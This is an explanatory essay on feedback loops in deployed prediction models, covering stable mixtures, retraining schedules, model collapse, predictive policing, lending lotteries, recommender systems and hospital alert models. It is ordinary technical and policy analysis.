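Farina and Perdomo proved that such mixtures are available however people respond to predictions. Their proof uses regret, a standard measure for methods that learn as data arrive. Regret is the total error of the models that a method deployed, minus the total error of the best single model in hindsight on the same records. A no-regret method is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero. The argument has three steps:

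1. Run a no-regret method for T rounds, and form a mixture that gives all T models equal probability.
2. Pick any rival model. On the records actually collected, the deployed models' average error exceeds the rival's by at most the regret divided by T.
3. Each record is a fresh draw from the data its own model induced, so the luck in the records averages out. The same limit therefore applies to the mixture's expected error.

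Retraining on all accumulated data is a no-regret method when the loss function has enough curvature. In the imaginary school, its average error over the first 100 rounds is 0.275, compared with 0.25 for the best single prediction on the same data. The gap of 0.025 is below the theorem's limit of 0.056.

The theorem requires no assumption about sensitivity, so it covers cut-offs and values of ρ far above 1. It requires bounded errors, and the usual no-regret methods also require a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least 0.25. This matters for neural networks, whose loss is rarely convex in their parameters.

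Stability also remains a weak kind of success: the forecaster whose calibrated forecasts explained nothing was using a stable mixture.

### What a random mixture means for the people scored

Under a mixture, chance decides how identical people are treated. The imaginary school would give half its identical students a prediction of 0.5 and extra help, and the other half a prediction of 0.51 and no extra help. Farina and Perdomo describe a version for Wisconsin in which the department would draw a model at random when it scored a student, and the student would respond to that score. Their guarantee covers only the average error over all students, so it doesn't limit the error for any one student or ensure that errors fall equally on different groups.

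Appeals would be awkward because rescoring a student would mean drawing a model again. To reproduce a decision, the department would need a record of which model produced the score. An equal mixture of all past models also includes the early, bad ones. After 100 rounds in the imaginary school, one student in every hundred would still get the second model's prediction of 1, which had the largest possible error.

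Lotteries can be a fair way to share scarce help, and random assignment makes it possible to measure what the help achieves. But a school that wants a lottery for those reasons should choose one openly and set the odds itself, because the odds in a stable mixture come from a calculation about retraining.

An institution can avoid the draw by continuing to retrain on all its data. Farina and Perdomo prove a similar guarantee for the whole sequence of models, namely that over time no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the same records. In the imaginary school, though, this is as arbitrary as a lottery, because only students in odd-numbered rounds get help.

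Farina and Perdomo show that the lottery is unnecessary when ρ is at most 1, because averaging the settings of the models in a slightly stricter kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model. Averaging doesn't work in the cut-off example. The average of 0.5 and 0.51 is 0.505, which is above the line, so nobody would get help, and retraining would jump to 0.

### How many deployments a mixture takes

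No-regret methods may need a great many deployments. For a convex loss with no guaranteed curvature, the limit on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as many models. Farina and Perdomo found a method that needs only about *d* log(1/ε) deployments, where *d* is the number of settings in the model and ε the tolerance. It works by elimination:

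1. Start with the region of all permitted settings, deploy a model from near its middle, and collect fresh data.
2. Work out from those data in which direction the error rises, and discard the part of the region on that side.
3. Repeat until the remaining region is tiny.
4. Without deploying anything further, calculate probabilities for the models already tried, so that no single model does noticeably better on their combined data.

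Each tenfold gain in accuracy now requires a fixed number of additional deployments, whereas the older approach multiplied the number required. A proof also shows that, for small tolerances, no method can do substantially better without assumptions about how people respond.

For a model with 40 settings and a tolerance of 0.01, the method would still need about 184 deployments, based on *d* log(1/ε) and leaving aside the constants that the formula omits. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen deployments a year, so the search would take about five years. Wisconsin's system used more than 40 student features and trained new models once a year. At that rate, the search would take nearly two centuries, and people would have to respond to predictions in the same way throughout. I don't expect anyone outside a fast-moving online platform to use the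 method as it stands.

### Latest data or older data as well

Most teams will keep one model in service and choose which records to fit it on. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied whether data snapshots from earlier rounds help retraining converge. Their ratio, which differs from ρ, measures how sensitive the data are to the model's predictions. Retraining on the latest snapshot converges if this ratio is below 1, and they show by example that this method's limit cannot be raised. Averaging the last two snapshots raises the limit to about 1.155, provided the mix of cases hardly changes from model to model. They also proved convergence for longer averages, but two snapshots gave the best limit they found.

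That is a small gain, but a worst-case limit doesn't show that older data help much more with some kinds of feedback than with others. The table illustrates this with the watch-time loop, using a signal of 10 minutes, a first prediction of 0, no penalty, and the same amount of data from every round.

| *b* | Latest round | Last two rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9: swings ever more widely | 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6: settles near 4.5 | 10, 4, 4.4, 4.5: settles near 4.5 |
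| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8: settles at 20 | 10, 12.5, 15.6, 17.0: settles at 20 | 10, 12.5, 13.8, 14.5: settles at 20, very slowly |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7: runs away | 10, 16, 25.6, 35.0: runs away | 10, 16, 20.4, 23.9: runs away slowly |

Retraining on older data as well works well when feedback is self-defeating, because successive overshoots cancel out. With two snapshots, the loop settles for any *b* between −2 and 1, compared with −1 to 1 for the latest round alone. When feedback is self-fulfilling, older data don't prevent a runaway, and they slow down a loop that would settle anyway. At *b* = 0.5, closing 99% of the gap takes about 3,000 rounds using all the data, but only seven using the latest round.

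The bottom right cell is the worrying one, because its predictions climb without limit, or until they reach the length of the video. The successive changes shrink every time (10, 6, 4.4 and 3.5), so an engineer who checked only those would wrongly conclude that the loop was settling. Shrinking changes are evidence of convergence only when each model learns from the latest data alone.

A model retrained on all accumulated data also adapts slowly to outside drift. If a recession begins after a lender has collected 60 equal monthly batches, the first month of the recession makes up only 1/61 of the next training set. The usual compromise is a moving window, which keeps only the most recent data. Wisconsin, for example, trained each model on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes it knew.

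### Deploying every update or waiting

A team also has to decide how much to update the model between deployments. In a 2020 paper, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared greedy deployment, which releases the model after every small update, with lazy deployment, which makes many updates on data collected under the current model before releasing the next one. Both converge when ρ is below 1, and which is faster depends on how strongly the model affects the data.

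The watch-time loop shows why. Suppose a greedy platform deploys each time it has moved a quarter of the way towards the retrained prediction, and a lazy one deploys only once it has moved the whole way. At *b* = 0.5, the greedy platform needs 35 deployments to close 99% of the gap to the prediction that retraining would leave unchanged, and the lazy one needs seven. At *b* = −1.2, the greedy platform more than halves that gap with every deployment, while the lazy one swings more widely each time. Waiting therefore takes fewer deployments when feedback is weak or self-fulfilling, but small steps are safer when it is strongly self-defeating.

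Deployments are often the scarcer resource, since each may need tests and a person's approval. Greedy updates give reviewers more models to check, though each differs less from the one before. Farina and Perdomo say it is an open question whether lazy updates also lead to stable mixtures when nothing is known about how people respond.

### When people respond slowly

All these comparisons assume that people respond fully before the next retraining. In 2022, Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj extended the convergence results to people who respond gradually. In each round, a share α of the data reflects the current model, and the remaining 1 − α carries over from the round before.

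A slow response steadies a loop that retrains every round. In the watch-time loop, it has the same effect as software that moves only a fraction α of the way to the retrained prediction. With *b* = −1.2 and α = 0.2, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.56, so the loop settles without swinging.

An engineer who estimates feedback from three successive models would get 0.56 and conclude that the feedback is moderately self-fulfilling, when it is strongly self-defeating. The engineer might also retrain less often to be safe. But after 11 rounds with the same model, 91% of the response is in the data and each retraining multiplies the distance by about −1.01, so a loop that would have settled with more frequent retraining swings for ever.

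A short trial of a new model is misleading in a similar way, because only a fifth of the model's effect has appeared after one round. Anyone setting the retraining schedule needs to know how quickly people respond as well as how strongly.

Some effects are delayed rather than gradual. Wisconsin's eighth-grade model for 2020–21 learned from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because later students had not yet reached the end of high school. Schools could have acted on scores for at least three of those five cohorts. Any effect of a 2015 score on a student's graduation therefore reached the training data about five years later, after the department had replaced the model several times. Perdomo and colleagues also found that characteristics of schools and districts, which change slowly, would have identified students for help about as well as individual scores did,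 so the state probably gained little from fitting a model of individual students every year.

The theorem on sequences of models covers slow and delayed responses of any form. But it compares the deployed models with a fixed rival model on the records that the deployed models produced. If the department had used the rival model for ten years, students might have behaved differently, and the theorem doesn't cover how well that model would then have done.

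### Language models trained on generated text

The choice between replacing and keeping old data also arises for language models, which increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality "model collapse."

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement training set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting the original articles, but the decline was minor when the team kept a tenth of the original data in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models on short stories. Error rose when each generation's text replaced the earlier data, but not when they added the new text to the old. The same happened with models that generate images and molecular structures.

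Hardt explains the stability with the same mathematics as the watch-time loop. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, and with unlimited data it reproduces the word frequencies in its training set. If 10% of every new training set is real text and the latest model generated the other 90%, the error shrinks by 10% each round, as it did for the click that depended 90% on placement, and nine-tenths of it is gone after 22 rounds. The real share can shrink too, as long as the shares add up to an unlimited total, which 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do but 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not.

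With no real text, the model in this theory stays the same, so the theory explains stability but not collapse, which requires limited data. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of real text, and a model generates 1,000 words to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word won't appear. If it doesn't, a successor that copies the observed frequencies will never produce it, and neither will any later model trained only on generated text. Bigger training sets delay the loss of any given word, but there are always rarer ones. Fresh real text can bring a lost word back, and keeping the original text in the training data prevents the loss.

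Hardt also calculates how much keeping all the data slows the removal of errors. Suppose a company never discards data and 10% of what it adds each round is real. As the pool grows, each new batch of real text makes less difference. After *t* rounds, the remaining error is proportional to *t* to the power −0.1, so removing nine-tenths of it takes more than ten billion rounds, compared with 22 when the company trains only on the newest mixture. If half of each addition is real, it takes about 130 rounds when the company keeps everything and four when it trains only on the newest mixture.

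If the company adds no new real text, the pool's word frequencies stay the same as in the original data. In a similar experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the original data were good, so staying close to them was a success. If a company's original data were biased, the bias would remain indefinitely, and the company's error measurements would look just as steady.

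## Repairing the record when the model decides which outcomes are seen

Decisions can determine which outcomes are recorded, a problem known as selective labels. For example, repayment records exist only for approved loans. A model retrained on such records tends to repeat the decisions that produced them, and choosing well between old and new data can't supply the missing outcomes.

Researchers have studied this problem closely in predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates crimes that officers discover on patrol from crimes that residents report. Only the discoveries depend directly on where the patrols went.

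### Patrols that follow past discoveries

Their model has one officer, two areas called A and B, and an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a past crime record in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day has three steps:

1. The software draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the area that matches its colour. The ball then goes back into the urn.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
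3. If the officer discovers one, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the crime rate is 10% in both areas, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The officer goes to A with probability 0.6, so A yields 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 discoveries a day on average, and B yields 0.04. The new records therefore split 60/40, like the old ones. An analyst would probably take this as confirmation that A has more crime, and nothing in the data would contradict it. In terms of the watch-time loop, the feedback coefficient is 1 and there is no signal, so retraining leaves any split unchanged.

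The 60/40 split is an average over many runs. In a single run, luck shifts the split early on, and the split settles as more balls are added. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the final split is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 60 red and 40 black, A usually ends up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols. With 6 red and 4 black, about one run in four ends with most patrols in B. With one of each, every split is equally likely. An officer could discover that the areas are the same by tossing a fair coin each morning to choose where to patrol, but this system's patrols never reveal it.

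### A small difference in crime rates

Now suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, so that B has 52.4% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that B will eventually receive practically all the patrols. Whatever the current split, a patrol in B is 1.1 times as likely to discover a crime, so the ratio of B's new records to A's is 1.1 times the ratio of their patrols. These records shift patrols toward B, and the same factor then applies to the new split. The software correctly identifies the area with more crime but greatly exaggerates the difference.

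"Eventually" can be a very long time. If the software keeps every record and starts from an even split, the number of A's records must typically grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B's share reaches 90%. If it retrains on only the latest batch, and each batch is large enough for luck to average out, B reaches 90% in 24 rounds. Keeping old data slowed the self-fulfilling watch-time loop in the same way.

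PredPol, one of the best-known American predictive policing products, gives more weight to recent crimes and trains on a limited window of records. Ensign and colleagues imitated this in their urn model by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. They started with records from the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime, 609 incidents in one and 379 in the other. They based the crime rates in the model on estimates of drug use. By those estimates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in simulations of 1,000 days it ended up with all of them.

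### Offsetting each discovery by the chance of a patrol

If 90% of patrols go to A, about 90% of discoveries will come from A even when crime is equally common in both areas. The repair removes this effect before the records reach the model. After each discovery, the software draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the second ball has the other colour. On an average day, the urn then gains:

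- from A: chance of a patrol in A × crime rate in A × chance of a patrol in B
- from B: chance of a patrol in B × crime rate in B × chance of a patrol in A

Both lines contain the same two patrol chances, so dividing one line by the other leaves only the ratio of the crime rates. With a 60/40 urn and a crime rate of 10% in both areas, each area adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.024 records a day, so new records split evenly and the old imbalance fades.

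The software could instead keep every discovery and weight it by 1 divided by the chance that a patrol was there. A discovery in A would count as 1/0.6, or about 1.7 records, and one in B as 1/0.4, or 2.5. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952 to correct for some people being more likely than others to be sampled. The method discards no data, which matters when discoveries are rare.

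Both versions need several things that a police force may not have:

- **A known chance of a patrol.** The urn chooses areas by lottery, so the odds are on record. PredPol's normal practice is to send officers to the places with the highest predictions. A place that never makes the list has no discoveries, and no weight can turn zero discoveries into an estimate.
- **A chance that isn't tiny.** If an area gets 1% of patrols, one discovery there counts as 100, and the estimate jumps about.
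- **Equal detection.** If officers search twice as hard in A, the repaired data will show twice as much crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries don't track true crime rates.

They also tried the repair on PredPol's published algorithm, replacing its ranking with a lottery between two areas. Across 300 simulated one-year runs, the unrepaired version gave very different patrol shares from run to run. With the repair, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct value. The repair changes only the data that go into the software, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code.

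### What residents' reports change

Police records also contain crimes that residents report, which come from both areas wherever the officer is. If residents report crime in proportion to its true rate, their reports supply the information the loop was missing. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' model to the areas with rates of 10% and 11%.

| Weight on residents' reports | Weight on discoveries | B's share of patrols in the long run |
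|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 52.4% (correct) |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports weaken the runaway without removing it. But the table also shows that little error remains when reports have half the weight. For the two Oakland areas, the same calculation gives the first area 59.9% of patrols, where 56.7% would be correct. However, PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway in their simulation, even with a large number of reports. The remedy is to apply the repair only to discoveries. Reports from the area that was not patrolled keep their full weight, because they are the only information about it that day.

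The weak point is the assumption that residents everywhere report the same proportion of crimes.

### Simulations with real cities' data

In the best-known study of the problem, *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income districts had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

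That first result involves no feedback, since the algorithm was reproducing a bias already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which every patrol raised the number of crimes observed at its location by 20%. The algorithm's predictions for targeted places then rose further and further above its predictions for other places. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols added that many records, not whether they do. The study also didn't use any forecasts that PredPol had issued to a police force, as The Markup (2021) noted.

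PredPol replied that it didn't forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, an explanation quoted in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. It also said that it didn't use arrests. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, said that its models covered property and violent crime and learned from victims' reports. These replies are substantial because they would remove most crimes discovered by police from the feedback loop.

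Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data included crime reports as well as arrests, and that drug crime was the offence for which an independent survey existed. Lum's main point was that victims' reports can be biased too, because communities differ in how readily they call the police.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested that possibility for Bogotá in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. A survey of about 10,000 residents had found that victims reported between 13% and 33% of crimes, depending on the district. The team simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported crimes, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day, the model chose 50 one-square-kilometre cells as hot spots.

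In Usaquén, where people were most likely to be victims of crime and least likely to report it, the model predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of crimes were reported, it predicted 126.1%. Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often still chose the wrong squares within a district. Correcting those choices would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas.

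Patrols had no effect on the data in this simulation, so the error could not grow through feedback. It wouldn't shrink either, because every new batch of reports would have the same gaps. The vendors' defence is therefore stronger against the charge of runaway feedback than against the charge of bias.

A police force that gives up prediction software is still subject to the feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime has been densest. They used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days under eight combinations of settings, and assumed that each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there. Patrols became more concentrated under both approaches.

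On average over the 300 days, PredPol's method detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. Semsar and colleagues warn that its bias grew faster, which could make it worse in the long run. But their results on speed are mixed. In five settings, this gap grew fastest under hot-spot maps based on a month of records. Some of the bias was also towards White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and its records, so a police force can't assume that another city's results apply to its own.

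### What researchers have measured in the field

There is good evidence that police records depend on where police direct their attention. Isaac (2018) reports in *Human in the Loop* that after New York's police changed their strategy in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Such arrests by the unit that patrolled public housing rose from none to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. It is implausible that marijuana use moved from the subway to public housing on that scale.

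Residents' reports also respond to policing, but much less. Isaac cites a 1998 study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.5% rise in the rate at which people reported household thefts. If neighbourhoods respond as weakly as cities, this effect is far too small to cause a runaway feedback loop by itself.

The most direct field test of PredPol's method took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*

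The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

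Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for care, though random assignment is a strong design whoever runs the trial. The bigger limitation is that the trial only compared the algorithm with human analysts. It shows that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, but Brantingham and colleagues say it can't show whether arrests were biased under both. It also couldn't detect runaway feedback, because the algorithm and the analysts took turns within the same division. If the algorithm's patrols distorted the crime records, the analysts would have been working from distorted records too. The longest of the three experiments lasted 239 days.

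Patrols can also reduce crime, an effect the urn model leaves out. Akpinar and colleagues mention a randomised trial in Pittsburgh that reported a 34% drop in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. At that rate, officers would add very few crimes to the records by discovering them on patrol. A similar trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction.

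*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closest to measuring the feedback itself. In November 2019, an unnamed large American police force changed the list of crimes that PredPol used. PredPol kept calculating patrol boxes from the old list in the background, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare similar boxes with and without instructions to patrol.

The instructions cut serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%, and raised calls about gunshots by about 0.6 per 1,000. The 95% interval for the first estimate runs from almost no effect to an effect twice as large. Since most of these incidents were inputs to the model, the feedback was self-defeating for serious crime and self-fulfilling for gunshot calls. The fall was about five times the rise, so patrols probably reduced the number of new records from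 the places they visited, the opposite of what happens in a runaway feedback loop.

Jabri also found suggestive evidence of more traffic incidents, which police mostly record when they are there to see them. The model didn't use these incidents, but a model that did would be more exposed to runaway feedback. The benefits were also uneven, as arrests for serious violent crime in and around the boxes fell among white people, with no matching fall among Black people.

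None of these field studies followed a police force through years of retraining to see whether its patrols kept concentrating on fewer areas. The runaway has been proved in an urn model and shown in simulations, while the field evidence covers separate links in the loop, some of which work against it. For anyone approving such a system, the kind of crime in the training data is probably the most important thing to check, because records of drug possession and traffic offences depend much more on officers being present than records of burglary do.

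### Lending to people the model would refuse

Ensign and colleagues list lending among the decisions with the same difficulty, but the bank's problem is harder than the officer's in one respect. The urn gives every area some chance of a patrol, while a bank with a fixed cut-off gives applicants below it no chance of a loan, so dividing by the chance of approval would mean dividing by zero.

One response is to guess the missing outcomes of rejected applicants from the outcomes of similar approved applicants. This works poorly where the bank most needs it, because applicants far below the cut-off have no similar approved applicants. For them, the guess extends the old model's pattern without anyone having checked that it holds.

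The bank can check the model's predictions by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it refuses 4,000 people a year because the model predicts that 30% of them would default. A repaid loan earns the bank $500 and a default costs it $3,000, so it breaks even at a default rate of about 14%. It now approves 200 of them by lottery and counts each outcome 20 times in the next training set, because each applicant had a 1 in 20 chance of approval.

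| True default rate among the refused | Defaults in 200 random loans | Result for the bank | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as predicted | 60 | Loses $110,000 | The refusals were justified |
| 10% | 20 | Gains $30,000 | Lending to the other 3,800 would have earned about $570,000 |

The bank can find out which row it is in only by running the lottery. Two hundred loans are enough to distinguish a default rate of 10% from one of 30%. They aren't enough to assess ten kinds of applicant separately, because 20 loans of each kind would leave a margin of about 13 percentage points around a rate of 10%. The bank must also wait as long as the loans take to repay before it has the result, and it must keep running the lottery if it wants to notice later changes.

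In the first row, the bank loses $110,000, which it may recover by charging other customers more. But 60 borrowers are left with debts they can't repay and damaged credit records, after the bank lent to them against its own forecast. In the second row, 3,600 of the 4,000 refused applicants would have repaid. Without the lottery, they go without loans because of an error that the bank can never detect from its own data.

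A bank can lower the cost of the lottery by approving at random, say, 1 in 5 applicants just below the cut-off and 1 in 100 of those far below it. It then learns quickly about the borderline cases and very slowly about the rest. It could also protect the borrowers by offering smaller loans or writing off their debts. But smaller loans are easier to repay, and some people may try less hard to repay a debt that the bank will forgive, so the outcomes would no longer show whether these applicants would repay an ordinary loan. The lottery must also comply with fair-lending rules.

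Random approvals resemble a holdout set because chance, rather than the model, selects the cases. In the simulated platform of Pagan and colleagues, noise had the same effect when it happened to push a few neglected users over the threshold. A lottery with recorded odds produces such cases reliably, and the bank can use the odds to calculate how much weight each outcome should have.

### Restaurants that drop out of the data

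Recommendation systems have the same problem on a larger scale, because a platform learns little about places it never recommends. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated this for restaurants and other food venues in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They took the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area from phone location data. On each food trip, a recommender offered up to 20 venues that were within reach and not yet full, and the resident chose one.

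The recommender retrained every week on the previous four months of visits, including those it had caused. A venue with no visits in that period dropped out of the training data, and the recommender stopped suggesting it. Each simulation ran for about three years and was compared with one in which the recommender trained only once.

With weekly retraining, between 21% and 71% of venues had no visits from the simulated residents by the end, depending on the area and the algorithm. Without retraining, the range was 5% to 30%. Weng and colleagues calculate that retraining caused 55% to 75% of the loss. In Boston, the share of unvisited venues levelled off within weeks when the recommender was trained only once, but grew throughout the three years when it was retrained. Losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that were quiet at the start, and somewhat heavier in poorer neighbourhoods than in richer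 ones.

The tested remedy re-ranks the recommendations by adding a bonus to each venue's score, which is larger the fewer residents have visited the venue recently. The table gives the results for Boston. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 for how well each algorithm ranks the venues that people visited, and the last column uses the strongest bonus tested that reduced that accuracy by no more than 15%.

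| Algorithm | What it recommends | Accuracy on past visits | Venues left unvisited | Change in unvisited venues after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | Places the resident already visits most | 0.322 | 45.8% | −58% |
| ItemKNN | Places that share visitors with the resident's usual ones | 0.308 | 21.0% | −54% |
| UserKNN | Places popular with similar residents | 0.271 | 61.8% | −75% |
| Markov | Places where people generally go next | 0.066 | 47.1% | −73% |

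The bonus works like the bank's lottery, since it sends some people to places the model would otherwise stop learning about. A gentler approach, which matched each resident's recommendations to their past share of less popular venues, barely helped. Those shares were already small, so the matched lists contained few such venues.

These figures don't predict how many restaurants would close. The simulated residents were a small part of each city's population, and a venue they all abandoned might still have had many other customers. In the main simulations, they also followed the recommendations on every food trip, which real people don't do. Weng and colleagues tested the re-ranking only in Boston, with one simulation for each result in the last column. The comparison between retraining and training once is more trustworthy than the totals, because everything else in the two simulations was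 the same.

An automated remediation loop that tests candidates on existing records would probably reject this repair, because the bonus lowered accuracy on past visits by 11% to 15%. Its benefit appeared only after people had acted on the new recommendations.

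## Telling drift the model caused from drift that came from outside

A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A hospital usually records every patient's outcome, but its model may have prompted a treatment that changed that outcome. If software warns that a patient is heading for septic shock and the doctors prevent it, the record shows a warning and no shock, as it would after a false alarm.

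### Two hospitals with the same record

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts a dangerous complication. Of every 1,000 patients, it flags 100, whose risk without extra treatment is 50%. The other 900 have a risk of 5%. During a trial period the doctors don't see the alerts. Then the model goes live, the doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents 60% of the complications in that group.

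| | Doctors can't see the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 100 flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Complications among the 900 unflagged | 45 | 45 |
| Precision: share of flagged patients who have the complication | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the complication whom the model flagged | 53% | 31% |

The model hasn't changed, and 30 fewer patients in every 1,000 are harmed. But both accuracy measures have fallen sharply, so most monitoring software would raise an alarm.

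Suppose a second hospital uses the same model, but its doctors ignore the alerts. Its surgeons have adopted a safer technique, which has lowered the flagged patients' risk from 50% to 20%. The record there also shows 20 complications among the flagged patients and 45 among the rest. This drift came from outside, and the model now overstates the risk, so retraining is the right response. At the first hospital, the model caused the drift, and retraining is dangerous. An engineer who sees only predictions and outcomes can't tell the two hospitals apart.

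### What retraining does to the first hospital

The retrained model estimates that patients of this kind have a 20% risk. If the hospital's cut-off for an alert is 30%, the new model doesn't flag them, the doctors stop the extra treatment, and 50 of them have complications again. The next retrained model estimates their risk at 50%, and the alerts come back. Like the imaginary school, the hospital alternates forever, in this case between 65 and 95 complications per 1,000 patients. Without retraining, it would have 65 every time.

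With a cut-off of 15%, the loop would settle instead, because a predicted risk of 20% would still trigger an alert. This is safer, but the prediction would now be the risk for a patient who gets the treatment. A doctor who mistook it for the risk without treatment might decide that the treatment wasn't worth the side effects.

Doctors may also adjust the amount of treatment to the score. Suppose they give the full treatment at a predicted risk of 50% and proportionally less at lower risks. The complication rate is then 50% minus 0.6 times the prediction, so the feedback coefficient is −0.6. Successive models predict 50%, 20%, 38% and 27%, and the loop settles at about 31%. The final model is stable and its predictions are accurate, but 31 of the 100 patients have complications, compared with 20 under the original model.

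Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They assume that a higher score always brings more treatment and that more treatment always lowers the risk. Under these assumptions, each kind of patient has exactly one prediction that retraining would leave unchanged. If raising that prediction by one percentage point would lower the true risk by a point or more, successive predictions end up alternating between two values. If doctors respond weakly enough to the score, the predictions settle. Neither the alternating nor the settled predictions generally give the fewest bad outcomes for the treatment available. The team also constructed a case in which each new model is fitted with a better method but performs worse in use, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

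### Evidence from patients' records

Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated such loops with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions, which according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* came from one health system in New York and another in Boston. They measured specificity, the share of patients without the bad outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the results for three scenarios:

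- A hospital uses a model that predicts death and retrains it once. The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, and later trains a new model to predict death. The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Even a careful team could easily miss the middle result. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the kidney model has altered the data for a model that hasn't been built yet. A team can't detect this from a log of one model's alerts. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track every patient whose care a prediction influenced, because most of the proposed remedies need that information.

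Retraining helps when the drift comes from outside. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model trained on hospital data from 2016 and 2017 to data from 2018 to 2023. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The unchanged model averaged 0.875, compared with 0.893 for a version retrained every six months and 0.892 for one retrained quarterly. The study simulated these predictions on past records, so they couldn't alter anyone's care.

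A model can appear to perform extremely badly when doctors act on its predictions. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model with an AUC of 0.86 and edited its data as if doctors had acted on it. Whenever the model flagged an untreated patient, they gave that patient some chance of being treated, and gave the treatment some chance of preventing the outcome. As both chances approached 100%, the measured AUC fell to 0.24, far worse than guessing, because treatment had prevented the outcome in the patients the model was right to flag.

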